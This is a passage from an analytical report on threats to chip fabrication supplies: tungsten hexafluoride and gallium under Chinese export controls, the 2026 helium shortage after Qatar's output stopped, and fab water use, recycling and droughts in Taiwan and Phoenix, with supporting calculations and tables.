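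The company's forecasts also make a planned exit unlikely. Kanto Denka Kogyo's *2026年３月期 決算説明会* (2026), a presentation from 25 May, forecasts that sales of specialty gases will rise from ¥42.9 billion to ¥65.5 billion in the year to March 2027, with higher sales in the second half, from October, than in the first. It forecasts that profit from the gases will fall from ¥4.4 billion in the first half to ¥2.6 billion in the second, partly because of the cost of tungsten. The company was evidently planning for tungsten to be expensive rather than unavailable. The sales forecast alone is not conclusive, because the company sells many other gases. But Bazilian and colleagues wrote in mid-July, after the supposed stop, that tungsten hexafluoride was still available.

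Both companies also have operations in China. Kanto Denka owns a plant there that makes tungsten hexafluoride, among other products. The plant has begun selling to Japan, though those sales may not include this gas. Central Glass has a joint venture with the Chinese company Grandit that can make 600 tonnes a year and is considering an expansion to 800. Central Glass controls the business that sells the gas, according to 钛媒体's *中巨芯：六氟化钨产能扩张正处内部决策阶段*. A Japanese supplier that cannot get Chinese powder may therefore still be able to sell gas that was made from it in China.

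Makers of metal-cutting tools, who use far more tungsten than chipmakers do, quickly found tungsten elsewhere, but at a high price. *China's tungsten export controls on Japan are backfiring* (Ge, 2026) reports that American exports of tungsten scrap to Japan rose 24-fold in the first quarter, and that Singapore overtook the United States as the largest supplier in April. Sumitomo Electric had bought about 30% of the raw material for its cutting tools from China. After those deliveries stopped, it raised some tool prices by up to 60%. Its new recycling plant will not open until early 2028.

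The gas itself roughly tripled in price. *六氟化钨暴涨*, by 研外之意, puts gas of 99.999% purity at 1,670 to 1,810 yuan a kilogram in June 2026, up from 523 yuan a year earlier. The purer grade used in advanced chips rose from 800–1,000 yuan to 2,200–3,000. If chipmakers paid 2,200 yuan for every kilogram they used, the world's annual bill would be $2.6 to $3.6 billion. Even $3.6 billion is less than 0.5% of worldwide chip sales in 2025, which were about $790 billion, so no fab had reason to stop because of the price. The increase did excite Chinese investors. Peric's shares had risen 865% since January and Haohua's had doubled, although the gas brought in only 0.13% of Haohua's revenue in 2025.

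China's restrictions only partly explain the higher price. DIGITIMES's *AI memory demand lifts WF6 prices* (2026) attributes the tight supply in July to AI servers and advanced memory. Liu's *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* (2026) reports that memory makers in South Korea, the United States and China were still adding capacity in September, and that Peric was expanding too. Chipmakers would be unlikely to build new production lines if they expected to have no tungsten for them. A shortage of the gas may still have slowed the growth of memory output, which would attract much less attention than a factory closing.

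### Gallium under licences and a ban

China had required licenses for gallium and germanium exports for more than a year before it banned sales of both metals to the United States on 3 December 2024. The ban came one day after Washington announced new controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It has since been suspended, but gallium shipments seem not to have recovered, according to CSIS. Buyers had few other suppliers. Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of nearly 9,800 for gallium production, on a scale where 10,000 means a single producer.

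AI accelerator production kept growing through the licences and the ban, but accelerators use hardly any gallium, so this growth is weak evidence of how the restrictions affected companies that depend on it. American companies that do had some protection, because a ban on the metal does not necessarily stop them from buying wafers or lasers that contain it. Rhodium Group, a research firm, finds that buyers generally import more critical minerals from China inside goods such as wafers, magnets and batteries than they import directly.

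A high price would do little harm here either. A gallium arsenide wafer 150 millimetres across contains about 30 grams of gallium, worth $15 at an assumed $500 a kilogram. If the price rose tenfold, the wafer would cost $135 more, spread over the thousands of small chips cut from it. The danger is that wafer makers in other countries also depend on Chinese gallium. The rules that China announced in October 2025 and then suspended would have applied to some foreign-made goods, and similar rules for gallium could stop chip makers from buying wafers made in those countries.

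### How long could fabs hold out?

In the yttrium and tungsten shortages, prices rose many times over while stocks, rerouted trade and engineering changes kept fabs running. Stocks help at once but run down. Rerouting works for as long as some other country still receives the material and can pass it on. New suppliers and new materials help only after qualification. A fab that cannot reroute its purchases has to live on its stocks until then, and the amount it needs is simple to work out:

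months of stock needed = share of supply lost × months until a replacement qualifies

| Supply lost | Stock needed for an 18-month wait | Stock needed for a 24-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (all Japanese tungsten hexafluoride) | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| 74% (the fall in Japan's yttrium imports) | 13 months | 18 months |
| 95% (the fall in Chinese yttrium exports to the US) | 17 months | 23 months |
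| 100% | 18 months | 24 months |

These figures assume that nobody saves any material. Losing both Japanese gas producers would be serious but survivable, particularly for a chipmaker that had already approved Peric. Peric's planned expansion of 1,000 tonnes in 2027 would replace nearly half the lost output.

Yttrium is a harder case. By mid-August, a Japanese company whose supply had been 74% below normal since January would have used between five and six months' worth of stock. To last 18 months in total, it would need almost eight months' worth more. Langford cites an Argus estimate that Japanese manufacturers could obtain about two-thirds of the rare earths they needed, and that government-backed projects were one to two years from large-scale production. If equipment makers get priority, as some engine makers did in North America, they could probably last until then. Otherwise, worn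 chamber parts might start to reduce the share of working chips in 2027.

China has so far cut off particular countries while supplying others. Sinolytics notes that tungsten deliveries continued to South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's memory. If China stopped selling both tungsten powder and finished gas to everyone, buyers could no longer reroute supplies through other countries. Mines outside China would still produce more than enough tungsten for the gas producers there, which make at most about 4,500 tonnes of gas a year. That gas contains 2,800 tonnes of tungsten, or about 15% of what those mines produce. But China is practically the only country that makes powder of the necessary purity in large, steady quantities, according to 虎嗅网. Other countries would have to build purification plants, and chipmakers would have to qualify the gas made from the new powder.

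A fab with six months of stock and no deliveries would then stand idle for 12 to 18 months. Recycled metal and existing non-Chinese powder would shorten the stoppage or limit it to part of the fab's output, though nobody has tested by how much. A complete cutoff would also hurt China, because its phone and computer makers buy foreign memory chips and processors. It is therefore much less likely than another selective cutoff, but the experience of 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to think that fabs could keep operating if one happened.

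## Helium and the supply loss of 2026

China's restrictions on yttrium and tungsten affected particular countries, and buyers elsewhere could still get both materials. The helium shortage of 2026 was closer to a worldwide cutoff, and most of the supply lost in March because of the war with Iran had still not returned in December. The shortage is therefore a harder test of whether chipmakers can keep producing.

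### What helium does in a fab

An etching machine works at close to a vacuum, so the helium behind the wafer is almost the only gas that can carry heat from the wafer into the cooled holder. Without it, some parts of the wafer would get hotter than others and etch at a different speed. Helium conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and three times as well as neon, and it doesn't react with anything in the chamber. Hydrogen conducts heat slightly better, but it is flammable and reacts with many materials.

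Technicians also use helium to find leaks in vacuum chambers. They spray it around the seals while an instrument connected to the chamber checks for helium inside. Helium atoms are small enough to pass through tiny cracks, and air contains so little helium that even a trace is easy to detect. In deposition, helium carries reactive chemicals to the wafer without reacting with them. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* lists no viable substitute for any of these uses, though some deposition processes already use nitrogen or argon as the carrier gas.

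Neon is as unreactive as helium, but there is far too little of it to replace helium in chipmaking. The world produced about 0.8 million cubic metres of neon in 2025, while chipmakers use at least 17 million cubic metres of helium a year.

Data centres also depend on helium for their hard disks. Manufacturers fill most disks of 10 terabytes or more with it because it is much less dense than air and so creates less drag on the spinning platters.

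### Why supply depends on natural gas

Helium forms underground as uranium and thorium decay, and some of it collects in the same rock formations as natural gas. To make liquefied natural gas (LNG), a plant cools the gas to about −162 °C. Helium stays a gas down to −269 °C, so the plant can draw it off once the rest has turned to liquid. Qatar's gas contains very little helium, and recovering it pays mainly because the LNG plants cool the gas anyway. If the plants stop, helium production stops too, no matter how much buyers offer.

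Western Canada is an exception. Companies there drill for helium mixed with nitrogen, away from natural gas deposits, according to *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026). Canada has a fifth of the world's helium reserves but only about 2% of production. It has no plant to liquefy helium for long journeys, so producers truck the gas to the United States.

Heat slowly leaks into even the best containers of liquid helium, and after 35 to 48 days the helium starts to boil off through the safety valves. Helium gas, however, can stay in an underground salt cavern for years. In July 2025, the industrial gas company Linde opened a cavern in Texas that can hold more than 85 million cubic metres, half of a year's world demand, according to *The AI economy runs on helium* (Lichtenberg, 2026). SupplyChainBrain's *War Shortage of Helium Looms for Hi-Tech Manufacturers, Others*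 reports that low prices in 2025 had encouraged producers to store their surplus.

### The loss of Qatar's helium

Iran first struck Ras Laffan, Qatar's main LNG complex, on 28 February, according to Tom's Hardware. Production stopped on 2 March. On 4 March, Chan reports, the state gas company declared force majeure, which releases a supplier from its contracts in an emergency. Qatar had produced 63 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, a third of the world total. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also trapped about 200 of the special containers that carry liquid helium. Suppliers had few spares because each container costs about $1 million.

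Physical damage caused only a small part of the loss. After more strikes on 18 and 19 March, the company said that repairs would take years and that annual helium exports would fall by 14%. That is about 9 million cubic metres, or less than 5% of world output. According to Asian Oil and Gas' *QatarEnergy's LNG Expansion Faces Delays from Hormuz Crisis* (2026), QatarEnergy's chief executive said in September that two damaged LNG production lines might take three years to repair, but that normal operations could resume within weeks of the strait reopening.

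The strait did not stay open long enough for Qatar to restore its output. In mid-June QatarEnergy was ready to bring its undamaged plants back to full output within a month, according to gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). Pakistan Today's *Qatar Pauses LNG Output Revival After Hormuz Tanker Attack* (2026) reports that QatarEnergy paused those plans in July after an attack on one of its tankers. By the end of August Qatar had exported 18 LNG cargoes, compared with 509 in the same period of 2025, according to MarineLink's *Qatar Extends LNG Force Majeure to Edison, Some Asian Clients* (2026). Helium output presumably fell about as far. On 5 December QatarEnergy's chief executive announced that force majeure would continue, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports.

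The makers of most AI chips were among the buyers most exposed to this loss. South Korea, home of Samsung and SK Hynix, bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's data centre processors, bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). The Taiwanese figure covers other gases as well as helium.

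### Two forecasts from March

Phil Kornbluth, a consultant with four decades in the helium industry, warned, "There is a tsunami coming, but it's still a thousand miles offshore." Edison Group's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock*, which quotes him, attributes the delay to containers that left before the strikes and were still arriving in Asia weeks later. It adds that ships avoiding the Gulf needed another 10 to 14 days on top of a normal month at sea, which brought the voyage close to the time limit for liquid helium.

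G. Dan Hutcheson of the chip research firm TechInsights expected the helium loss to have little effect on chip sales, calling it a "nothing burger". *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (Hutcheson, 2026) looked at nine earlier disasters, one of which removed half of the world's capacity for a chip packaging material. In the twelve months after these disasters, chip sales averaged slightly more than their five-year moving average. Shortages can raise sales figures by raising prices, but the number of chips sold was also about half a percent above its average.

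The use of a five-year average weakens this evidence. The average is centred on each month, so it includes the months after the disaster, and a long slump would lower it too. Hutcheson also concedes that the small differences could be noise. Still, the figures show no collapse in chip output, and a collapse would have been visible.

The two forecasts are compatible because Kornbluth was describing the helium market and Hutcheson was describing chip sales. Kornbluth also expected suppliers to favour chipmakers. The Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure* conflicts more directly with Hutcheson's forecast. It predicted that chip manufacturing could face "meaningful constraints" if the disruption lasted through the end of the summer.

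### Prices rose and chip production continued

The disruption did outlast the summer, and Hutcheson's forecast has held up better. *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on chip sales or production after ten weeks. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected securing its supplies to cost it about half a percentage point of profit margin in each quarter of 2026. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad disruption at the end of July.

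As of early December, no chipmaker appears to have announced a production cut caused by helium. The chemist told Marketplace in November that she knew of no closures, but she was not speaking for the industry, and the same article reports that one of the three suppliers of the Minnesota chipmaker Polar Semiconductor had restricted deliveries. A small cut at one fab could easily go unnoticed, especially if the company dropped its least profitable chips first. Intel's chief executive was still calling helium an overlooked bottleneck in June (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*), even though Intel gets most of its helium from American sources.

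Spot prices had doubled by late March and tripled by October, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*. Contract prices, which apply to nearly all sales, rose much less. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July (Chiang, 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*).

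These increases are roughly what the US Geological Survey's helium elasticities imply. Without Qatar, world supply would have been about 29% below 2025 demand. If other producers added nothing, the price would rise about 4.4-fold. If they responded as much as they usually do within a year, it would rise by about 50%.

Asian chipmakers turned to the United States, the largest producer, with 81 million cubic metres in 2025. By July it had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). New production takes years, so much of the extra helium must have come from stocks or from other customers. Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) reports that the United States was short of helium too.

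Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China banned them temporarily on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets the Chinese ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption. China had already moved to build a reserve in June, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). The ban probably removed little helium from the world market, because China can make only about 1.2 million cubic metres of ultra-pure helium a year. The effect would be larger if Chinese traders had been reselling imported gas.

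On 23 October the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials. The listing makes more federal financing available to producers (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). The government had finished selling its own helium system, including a large underground store, only two years earlier.

### How chipmakers got enough

Other users gave up more helium than chipmakers did. Estimates of the chip industry's share of demand range from 10–15%, in Krugel's article, to about a quarter, which Moody's gave Petroni and Orru. The table shows how much other users would have to cut if chipmakers bought as much as before and nobody drew on stocks. It uses Moody's estimates for 2025 of 184 million cubic metres of supply and 170 million of demand.

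| Millions of cubic metres a year | Chips use 12.5% | Chips use 25% |
|---|---|---|
| World supply without Qatar | 121 | 121 |
| Needed by chipmakers | 21 | 42 |
| Left for everyone else | 100 | 79 |
| Everyone else's normal demand | 149 | 128 |
| Cut for everyone else | 33% | 38% |

This is partly because chipmakers could outbid other users, but suppliers also rationed helium directly. Kornbluth said in a webinar cited by ChemAnalyst's *Helium Supplies Tighten, Forcing Prioritization Toward Critical Industries* that at least half of the leading suppliers had introduced some form of allocation. *Is There a Helium Shortage?* (Haynes, 2026), an article from an American gas distributor, describes sellers putting healthcare first and adding surcharges to what they could deliver.

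Stocks covered some of the gap. Samsung and SK Hynix began the year with enough helium to last until at least June. Without Qatar, supply over the nine months to early December would have fallen about 37 million cubic metres short of 2025 demand. A full Linde cavern could have covered that shortfall twice, but producers don't say how much helium their caverns contain. The entire world surplus of 2025, 14 million cubic metres, would have filled only a sixth of such a cavern. Moody's says the world's caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. If that refers to the gas stored and not to capacity, chipmakers still had a large reserve to draw on.

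Recycling reduces how much a fab has to buy in the first place. The fab collects used helium from its machines, removes the contamination and compresses the gas for reuse:

helium bought = helium used × (1 − share recovered)

TSMC recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson. A fab that recovers 80% buys 20 units for every 100 it uses. If it lost a third of its deliveries, it could keep running normally by raising its recovery rate to about 87%. After the same loss, a fab with no recycling would have to buy and install equipment to recover a third of its helium. Samsung has a recycling system and is expanding its use, and Chinese companies are developing systems that recover up to 98%. Some helium will always escape, because gas sprayed around a chamber during a leak test disperses into the room.

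### Neon in 2022

Chipmakers had faced a similar shortage of neon four years earlier. Ukrainian companies purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, which lithography lasers need, and the two largest stopped work when Russia invaded in February 2022. Neon became many times more expensive, but chip production continued.

Neon supply was easier to rebuild than helium supply. Neon comes from the air, so a large plant that separates air into oxygen and nitrogen can add equipment to collect it, and producers in China and South Korea expanded. Air contains too little helium to collect profitably, so new helium usually requires a suitable gas field. Fabs could also recycle neon more fully, because it leaves a laser through an exhaust pipe. Lichtenberg reports that the 2022 shock led fabs to invest in neon recycling, but that they have almost no opportunity to recycle the helium used in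 leak detection.

### If Qatar's helium never returned

The market could easily absorb the permanent loss of the 9 million cubic metres that depend on the damaged equipment, since it had a surplus of 14 million before the war. Losing all of Qatar's output for good would be much more serious. Other users have managed partly by postponing work, which is harder for a laboratory to do for ten years than for six months. The helium stored in caverns would also run out eventually.

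Chipmakers could probably still get enough helium at first. Even if they use a quarter of all helium, that is only about a third of what the world produces without Qatar. If their use grew by 10% a year and no new supply appeared, they would need all the helium produced outside Qatar after about 11 years. If Qatar were producing normally, they would not need the world's entire output until about year 15.

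New supply would probably bring the price back down. The US Geological Survey's long-run elasticities for helium imply that the price would eventually settle only about 8% higher. That is likely too optimistic, because companies built much of the past capacity alongside gas projects that would have gone ahead anyway. A project in Wyoming and several in Canada could add helium, but Kornbluth told Marketplace that raising money is the biggest hurdle for new producers. He also thinks the shortage would probably end as soon as the Strait of Hormuz opened, which gives investors a good reason to hesitate.

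Chipmakers kept most of their helium supply, so they have not had to find out how many chips they could make with much less. A second large loss could force them to. If American helium disappeared as well as Qatar's, the world would have about 40 million cubic metres a year, slightly less than the higher estimate of what chipmakers use. Hospitals, laboratories and rocket companies would need some of that, and much of it would come from Russia, whose helium the United States and the European Union have banned. Asian chipmakers now depend on the United States instead of Qatar, so an American export ban would hurt them more than it would have before the war.

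## Water in chip factories

A water shortage would start near the fab, with a dry year in the river basin that supplies it, whereas a war in the Gulf cut off helium to fabs on the other side of Asia. Unlike with helium, a fab can use water several times, and a city or company can make more by cleaning sewage or removing salt from seawater.

### Making and using ultrapure water

Fabs start with tap water or reclaimed water (treated wastewater). Filters catch grit, and activated carbon removes chlorine and many organic compounds. Pumps then force the water through reverse osmosis membranes, which leave nearly all the dissolved salt behind in a smaller waste stream. Ion exchange resins take out most of the remaining ions. Ultraviolet lamps break down the last organic molecules, and very fine filters catch the remaining particles.

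Keeping the water pure is harder than purifying it. Slava Libman of the water consultancy FTD Solutions told Semiconductor Engineering that purifying raw water is "not that complicated", but that the equipment adds contamination. Tank linings and seals release traces of organic material, and the ultraviolet lamps produce hydrogen peroxide, which can harm production.

Each litre of ultrapure water usually touches a wafer only once. The used rinse water is often still clean enough for cooling towers, or for scrubbers, which wash harmful gases out of the exhaust air. The fab can also purify some of it into ultrapure water again. Reuse works only if the fab keeps its drains separate, because a little acid or metal would contaminate a large volume of nearly clean water. TSMC sorts its wastewater into 39 separate streams.

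### Use, intake, reuse and consumption

Published figures for a fab's "water use" can refer to very different quantities. Gross use counts water every time the fab uses it. Intake, or withdrawal, is the water that comes in from outside, and the difference between the two is reused water. Consumption is the part of the intake that doesn't leave as wastewater, mostly because it evaporates from cooling towers.

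The table applies these definitions to the figures in TSMC's 2025 sustainability report.

| TSMC worldwide, 2025 | Million cubic metres |
|---|---|
| Intake of tap water | 127 |
| Intake of reclaimed water | 23 |
| Reuse inside the fabs | 319 |
| Gross use (intake plus reuse) | 469 |
| Wastewater discharged | 98 |
| Consumption (intake minus discharge) | 52 |

A report could therefore correctly give TSMC's water use as 469, 150 or 52 million cubic metres. The last figure is probably a little low, because the fabs also collect rain and condensation from their air conditioning.

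Recycling rates cause similar confusion. TSMC reports that it recycled between 85% and 90% of its process water each year from 2021 to 2025, but that figure excludes water for cooling and other services. For the company as a whole, reuse was about 68% of gross use.

### How much water a wafer needs

In 2025, TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15 million 300-millimetre wafers. Its water intake therefore averaged about 10,000 litres per wafer, including 8,500 litres of tap water. *Beyond Performance* (2025), a study of the environmental impact of databases, uses a figure of 7.8 litres per square centimetre, or about 5,500 litres per wafer. TSMC's figure is higher partly because it includes water for new fabs that were producing few wafers for sale.

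A formula converts this into water per chip:

water per working chip = water per cm² × chip area / share of chips that work

*ThirstyFLOPS* (2025), which models the water footprint of supercomputers, uses the same inputs. If an AI processor has an area of 8 square centimetres and 70% of the chips work, making one takes about 90 litres of water with the lower figure and 160 litres, roughly one bathtub, with TSMC's. Making the memory packaged with the processor takes additional water.

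Wafers with more layers need more rinsing, so TSMC also reports its tap water use per mask layer. A mask carries the pattern for one layer of the chip.

| Year | Tap water, million cubic metres | Litres per wafer mask layer | Compared with 2010 (140.9 litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 82.8 | 119.9 | −14.9% |
| 2022 | 104.6 | 137.3 | −2.6% |
| 2023 | 101.0 | 176.4 | +25.2% |
| 2024 | 109.2 | 161.0 | +14.3% |
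| 2025 | 127.1 | 153.3 | +8.8% |

In 2024 TSMC used 14.3% more water per layer than in 2010. Its use per layer fell in 2025 but was still far above that year's target of 2.7% below the 2010 level. The company blames new fabs that are still testing their production lines and used about 20% of its tap water. It says that without them the 2025 figure would have been 122.3 litres per layer, or 13.2% below 2010. That is consistent with its figures if the new fabs produced almost nothing. But a growing chipmaker always has new fabs, and they draw water from the same reservoirs as the others.

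TSMC now uses a different measure, the share of its water use that it replaces or returns. The measure counts reclaimed water, desalinated seawater and projects such as refilling aquifers. The share was 21% in 2025, and the company aims for more than 65% by 2030.

Newer generations of chips need more water per wafer, mainly because they take more steps to make. The Belgian research centre imec estimates that ultrapure water use per wafer rises 2.3-fold between the 28-nanometre generation, which dates from about 2011, and today's 2-nanometre generation. An imec presentation published by the industry association SEMI (2024) shows that water use tracks the number of process steps across generations. Sharper lithography can reverse part of the increase by printing in one pass a pattern that used to take several. Water use per transistor still falls, because newer wafers hold far more transistors.

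### What recycling can achieve

The calculation is the same as for recycled helium:

fresh intake = gross use × (1 − recycled share)

TSMC's first three fabs in Phoenix, Arizona, would together use 16.4 million gallons of water a day (a US gallon is about 3.8 litres), according to Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities*. The city would supply about 4.2 million of those gallons, which implies that 74% would be recycled. The first fab already uses about 4.75 million gallons a day and recycles 65%, so it needs about 1.7 million from the city. TSMC is building a treatment plant that should raise the recycling rate to 85% when it opens in 2028, and later to 90% or more.

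| Recycled share | City water for the three fabs, million gallons a day | Gross use possible with the same city water (65% recycled = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5.7 | 1 |
| 74% | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 85% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 0.8 | 7 |

Raising the recycled share of water from 65% to 90% allows 3.5 times the gross use on the same supply. Each further percentage point saves the same amount of water but increases the possible gross use by a larger proportion, so going from 90% to 95% doubles it.

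Evaporation limits how much water a fab can recycle. Across all of TSMC's sites, consumption was about 11% of gross use. Even if those fabs recycled all their wastewater, they would have to replace the 11% that evaporated, so their recycled share could not exceed 89%. A fab in hot, dry Phoenix loses more of its water in cooling towers than the same fab would in a mild, damp climate. The 90% target for Phoenix may apply only to the wastewater that enters the treatment plant. In that case, the 3.5-fold gain is a best case for the site as a whole.

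A fab can evaporate less water by using dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, but these take up more space and cool less well in hot weather. It can also fill its cooling towers with reclaimed water. Intel's three advanced fabs at its Ocotillo site near Phoenix would draw about 14 million gallons a day at full production, about 10 million of it reclaimed. Reclaimed water made up 97.6% of the intake at a Singapore fab owned by the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC in 2024, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

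### The last few per cent

Recycling gets harder as the recycled share rises, because the salt stays behind. If a plant recovers 90% of the water in a waste stream, the salt in the remaining water is ten times as concentrated. At 99% recovery, it is a hundred times as concentrated. Reverse osmosis membranes cannot handle such strong brine, so the plant has to boil off the rest of the water. Phoenix tap water adds to the difficulty because it contains more calcium and magnesium than Taiwan's, and both leave hard scale on equipment.

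Boiling away a cubic metre of water takes about 630 kilowatt-hours of heat, so boiling off a million gallons of brine a day would take about 100 megawatts. Practical evaporators recover most of the heat by compressing the steam and using it to warm more brine, but they still need far more electricity per litre than membranes do. The plant then has to dispose of the salt and other solids that remain. Neither TSMC nor Phoenix has published what the final stage of recycling will cost.

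Semiconductor Engineering also describes how water reused many times can build up traces of contaminants that routine tests miss, which puts chips at risk because some of that water has to return to the ultrapure supply. According to the article, some companies choose zero liquid discharge, in which no wastewater leaves the site, mainly because this is easier than proving that their wastewater meets strict limits on PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals used in chipmaking. A company with cheaper ways to obtain water would therefore probably stop well short of total recycling unless the rules required it.

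### Why water is a local limit

TSMC's intake of 150 million cubic metres is about 0.004% of the roughly 4 trillion cubic metres of fresh water that people withdraw worldwide each year. Chipmaking could grow many times over without noticeably changing the world total. But water is heavy and cheap, so moving it far usually costs more than the water is worth.

Water is also hard to store. A fab can keep several months' supply of yttrium parts or tungsten gas in a warehouse, but a month of tap water for TSMC's fabs in Hsinchu, where the company has its headquarters, would fill nearly 1,200 Olympic swimming pools. TSMC takes a substantial part of the local water supply in two places.

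| Science park | TSMC's use, cubic metres a day | Regional supply, cubic metres a day | TSMC's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu | 98,000 | 660,000 | 14.8% |
| Tainan | 120,000 | 970,000 | 12.4% |
| Taichung (Central Taiwan) | 62,000 | 1,600,000 | 3.9% |
| Kaohsiung (Nanzih) | 19,000 | 1,680,000 | 1.1% |

A litre of water therefore matters more where water is scarce. *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal* (2025) weights the water that Intel's American fabs consume by how scarce water is expected to be nearby over the coming decades. An Oregon site consumes the most, at 18.2 billion litres a year, but the Arizona fabs have a much greater impact after weighting.

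### The Taiwan drought of 2021

Taiwan is one of the rainiest places in the developed world, but it gets much of its water from summer typhoons. In 2020, for the first time since 1964, no typhoon reached land during the rainy season. The government began rationing water late that year. By spring, some reservoirs were below 5% of capacity, according to Interconnected Disaster Risks' *Taiwan drought*.

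Officials asked industry for increasingly large cuts in water use. Factories in several northern and central cities had to cut their use by up to 11%, according to Nikkei Asia's *Taiwan’s chip industry under threat as drought turns critical*. AmCham Taiwan's *Water Shortage Threatens Taiwan’s Tech Industry Development* (2021) gives 13% for companies in Hsinchu's science park. From 6 April, two science parks in Taichung, where TSMC and the American memory maker Micron have factories, received 15% less water, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip makers’ water supplies cut as drought threatens island’s reserves*. Households and other non-industrial users in Taichung and neighbouring Miaoli had no water for two days a week.

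Farmers gave up the most when the government stopped irrigation on 183,000 acres (74,000 hectares), about a fifth of Taiwan's irrigated land, and paid them compensation. The Japan Times (2021), in a report from the New York Times, quotes Chuang Cheng-deng, a Hsinchu rice farmer who feared customers would find other suppliers and not come back. Another grower said chipmakers "don't feel any of this at all". The deputy head of the water agency replied that harvests would have been poor even with irrigation, so sending scarce water to farms would have hurt everyone.

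Assuming a hectare of rice needs 10,000 cubic metres of water per crop, stopping irrigation reduced demand by about 740 million cubic metres. TSMC's Taiwan factories used 63 million cubic metres in 2019. Much of the water the farmers would have used was not available that spring, but a tenth of the 740 million would have supplied those factories for a year at their 2019 rate.

The government also seeded clouds from aircraft, built a desalination plant in Hsinchu and connected the city by pipeline to the wetter north. TSMC trucked in water from other parts of the island, but trucks can make up only a small shortfall. Its Hsinchu fabs used 63,000 tonnes a day in 2019, so replacing 13% of that would have taken about 400 trips a day by 20-tonne tankers. The company presumably covered part of the cut by using less water.

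Barrett (2021) reports in *Taiwan’s drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use* that TSMC repeatedly said from February to May that the drought had not affected production. The company had an interest in reassuring its customers, but carmakers and electronics companies were short of chips at the time and would have noticed a large drop in deliveries. Heavy rain arrived in June, so the drought did not show how fabs would cope with a much deeper cut in their water supply.

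Taiwan had another drought in 2023, and many of its largest chip factories cut their water use by an average of about 10%, according to the American public radio station WYSU (2023). As with helium in 2026, chipmakers kept most of their supply while other users went without. In Taiwan this was mainly a government decision. Water there is so cheap that price had little effect on who got it, and a hydraulic engineer told The Japan Times that low water charges were the "biggest problem" behind the shortages.

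### What a secure supply costs

Chipmakers could afford to pay far more for water than they do. TSMC's net income in 2025 was NT$1.72 trillion (about $55 billion at 31 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar), or about $3,700 for each wafer it shipped. Suppose all of its water were desalinated seawater at $2 a cubic metre, an assumed price on the high side for large plants. At 10 cubic metres per wafer, the water would cost $20, or about 0.5% of the profit. TSMC does not publish wafer prices, but they must exceed the profit per wafer, so water would be an even smaller share of the price, especially for advanced wafers, which are the most expensive. Even a large increase in the cost of water would therefore barely change the price of a chip.

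Phoenix is building a plant to turn sewage into drinking water, which could cost more than $359 million to build and $8.5 million a year to run, according to NPR's *Arizona's taps won't run dry, but water bills will go up*. Over 20 years, ignoring interest, that is about $26 million a year. If TSMC paid for the whole plant, the yearly cost would equal about 0.05% of its 2025 profit.

In 2025 TSMC signed contracts for another 136,000 cubic metres a day of desalinated seawater, equal to 45% of the tap water its Taiwan fabs now use. At $2 a cubic metre, this water would cost about $100 million a year. Desalination takes roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per cubic metre, so the contracts would add less than 1% to the company's electricity use.

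Reclaimed water can be purer than tap water. TSMC found that its reclaimed supply contained less organic matter and fewer dissolved ions, which let it cut its use of several purification chemicals by more than 20%. In 2025, reclaimed water replaced 18% of the tap water that TSMC's Taiwan fabs would otherwise have needed.

### Droughts, permits and rival claims

Pipelines and treatment plants take time to build even when money is available, and a drought may come before they are finished. On 1 January 2027, a federal plan will cut Arizona's supply from the Colorado River by 27%. The river provides about 40% of Phoenix's drinking water, so a proportional cut would remove about 11% of the city's supply. North Phoenix, where TSMC has its fabs, depended largely on the Colorado until 2023, when the city finished a $300 million pipeline that brings water from the Salt and Verde rivers.

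The City of Phoenix's *Phoenix Calls for New Federal Funds, Basin-Wide Action Following Colorado River Decision* says the cut does not bring immediate restrictions for customers, because the city can draw on water it has stored underground. Under a proposed agreement between the affected states, Arizona would lose 760,000 acre-feet a year (about 940 million cubic metres), which is about 160 times what TSMC's three fabs would take from the city. The fabs would use too little water to have much effect on Arizona's shortage, and the city could find water for them elsewhere if it wanted to keep them supplied.

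Long-term planning is harder. The federal government can raise the water cuts for Arizona, California and Nevada to as much as 40% from 2028, and the states have to renegotiate every two years. New treatment plants take more than two years to build. Phoenix expects its sewage plant to deliver drinking water in early 2029 and a larger shared plant to open by 2033.

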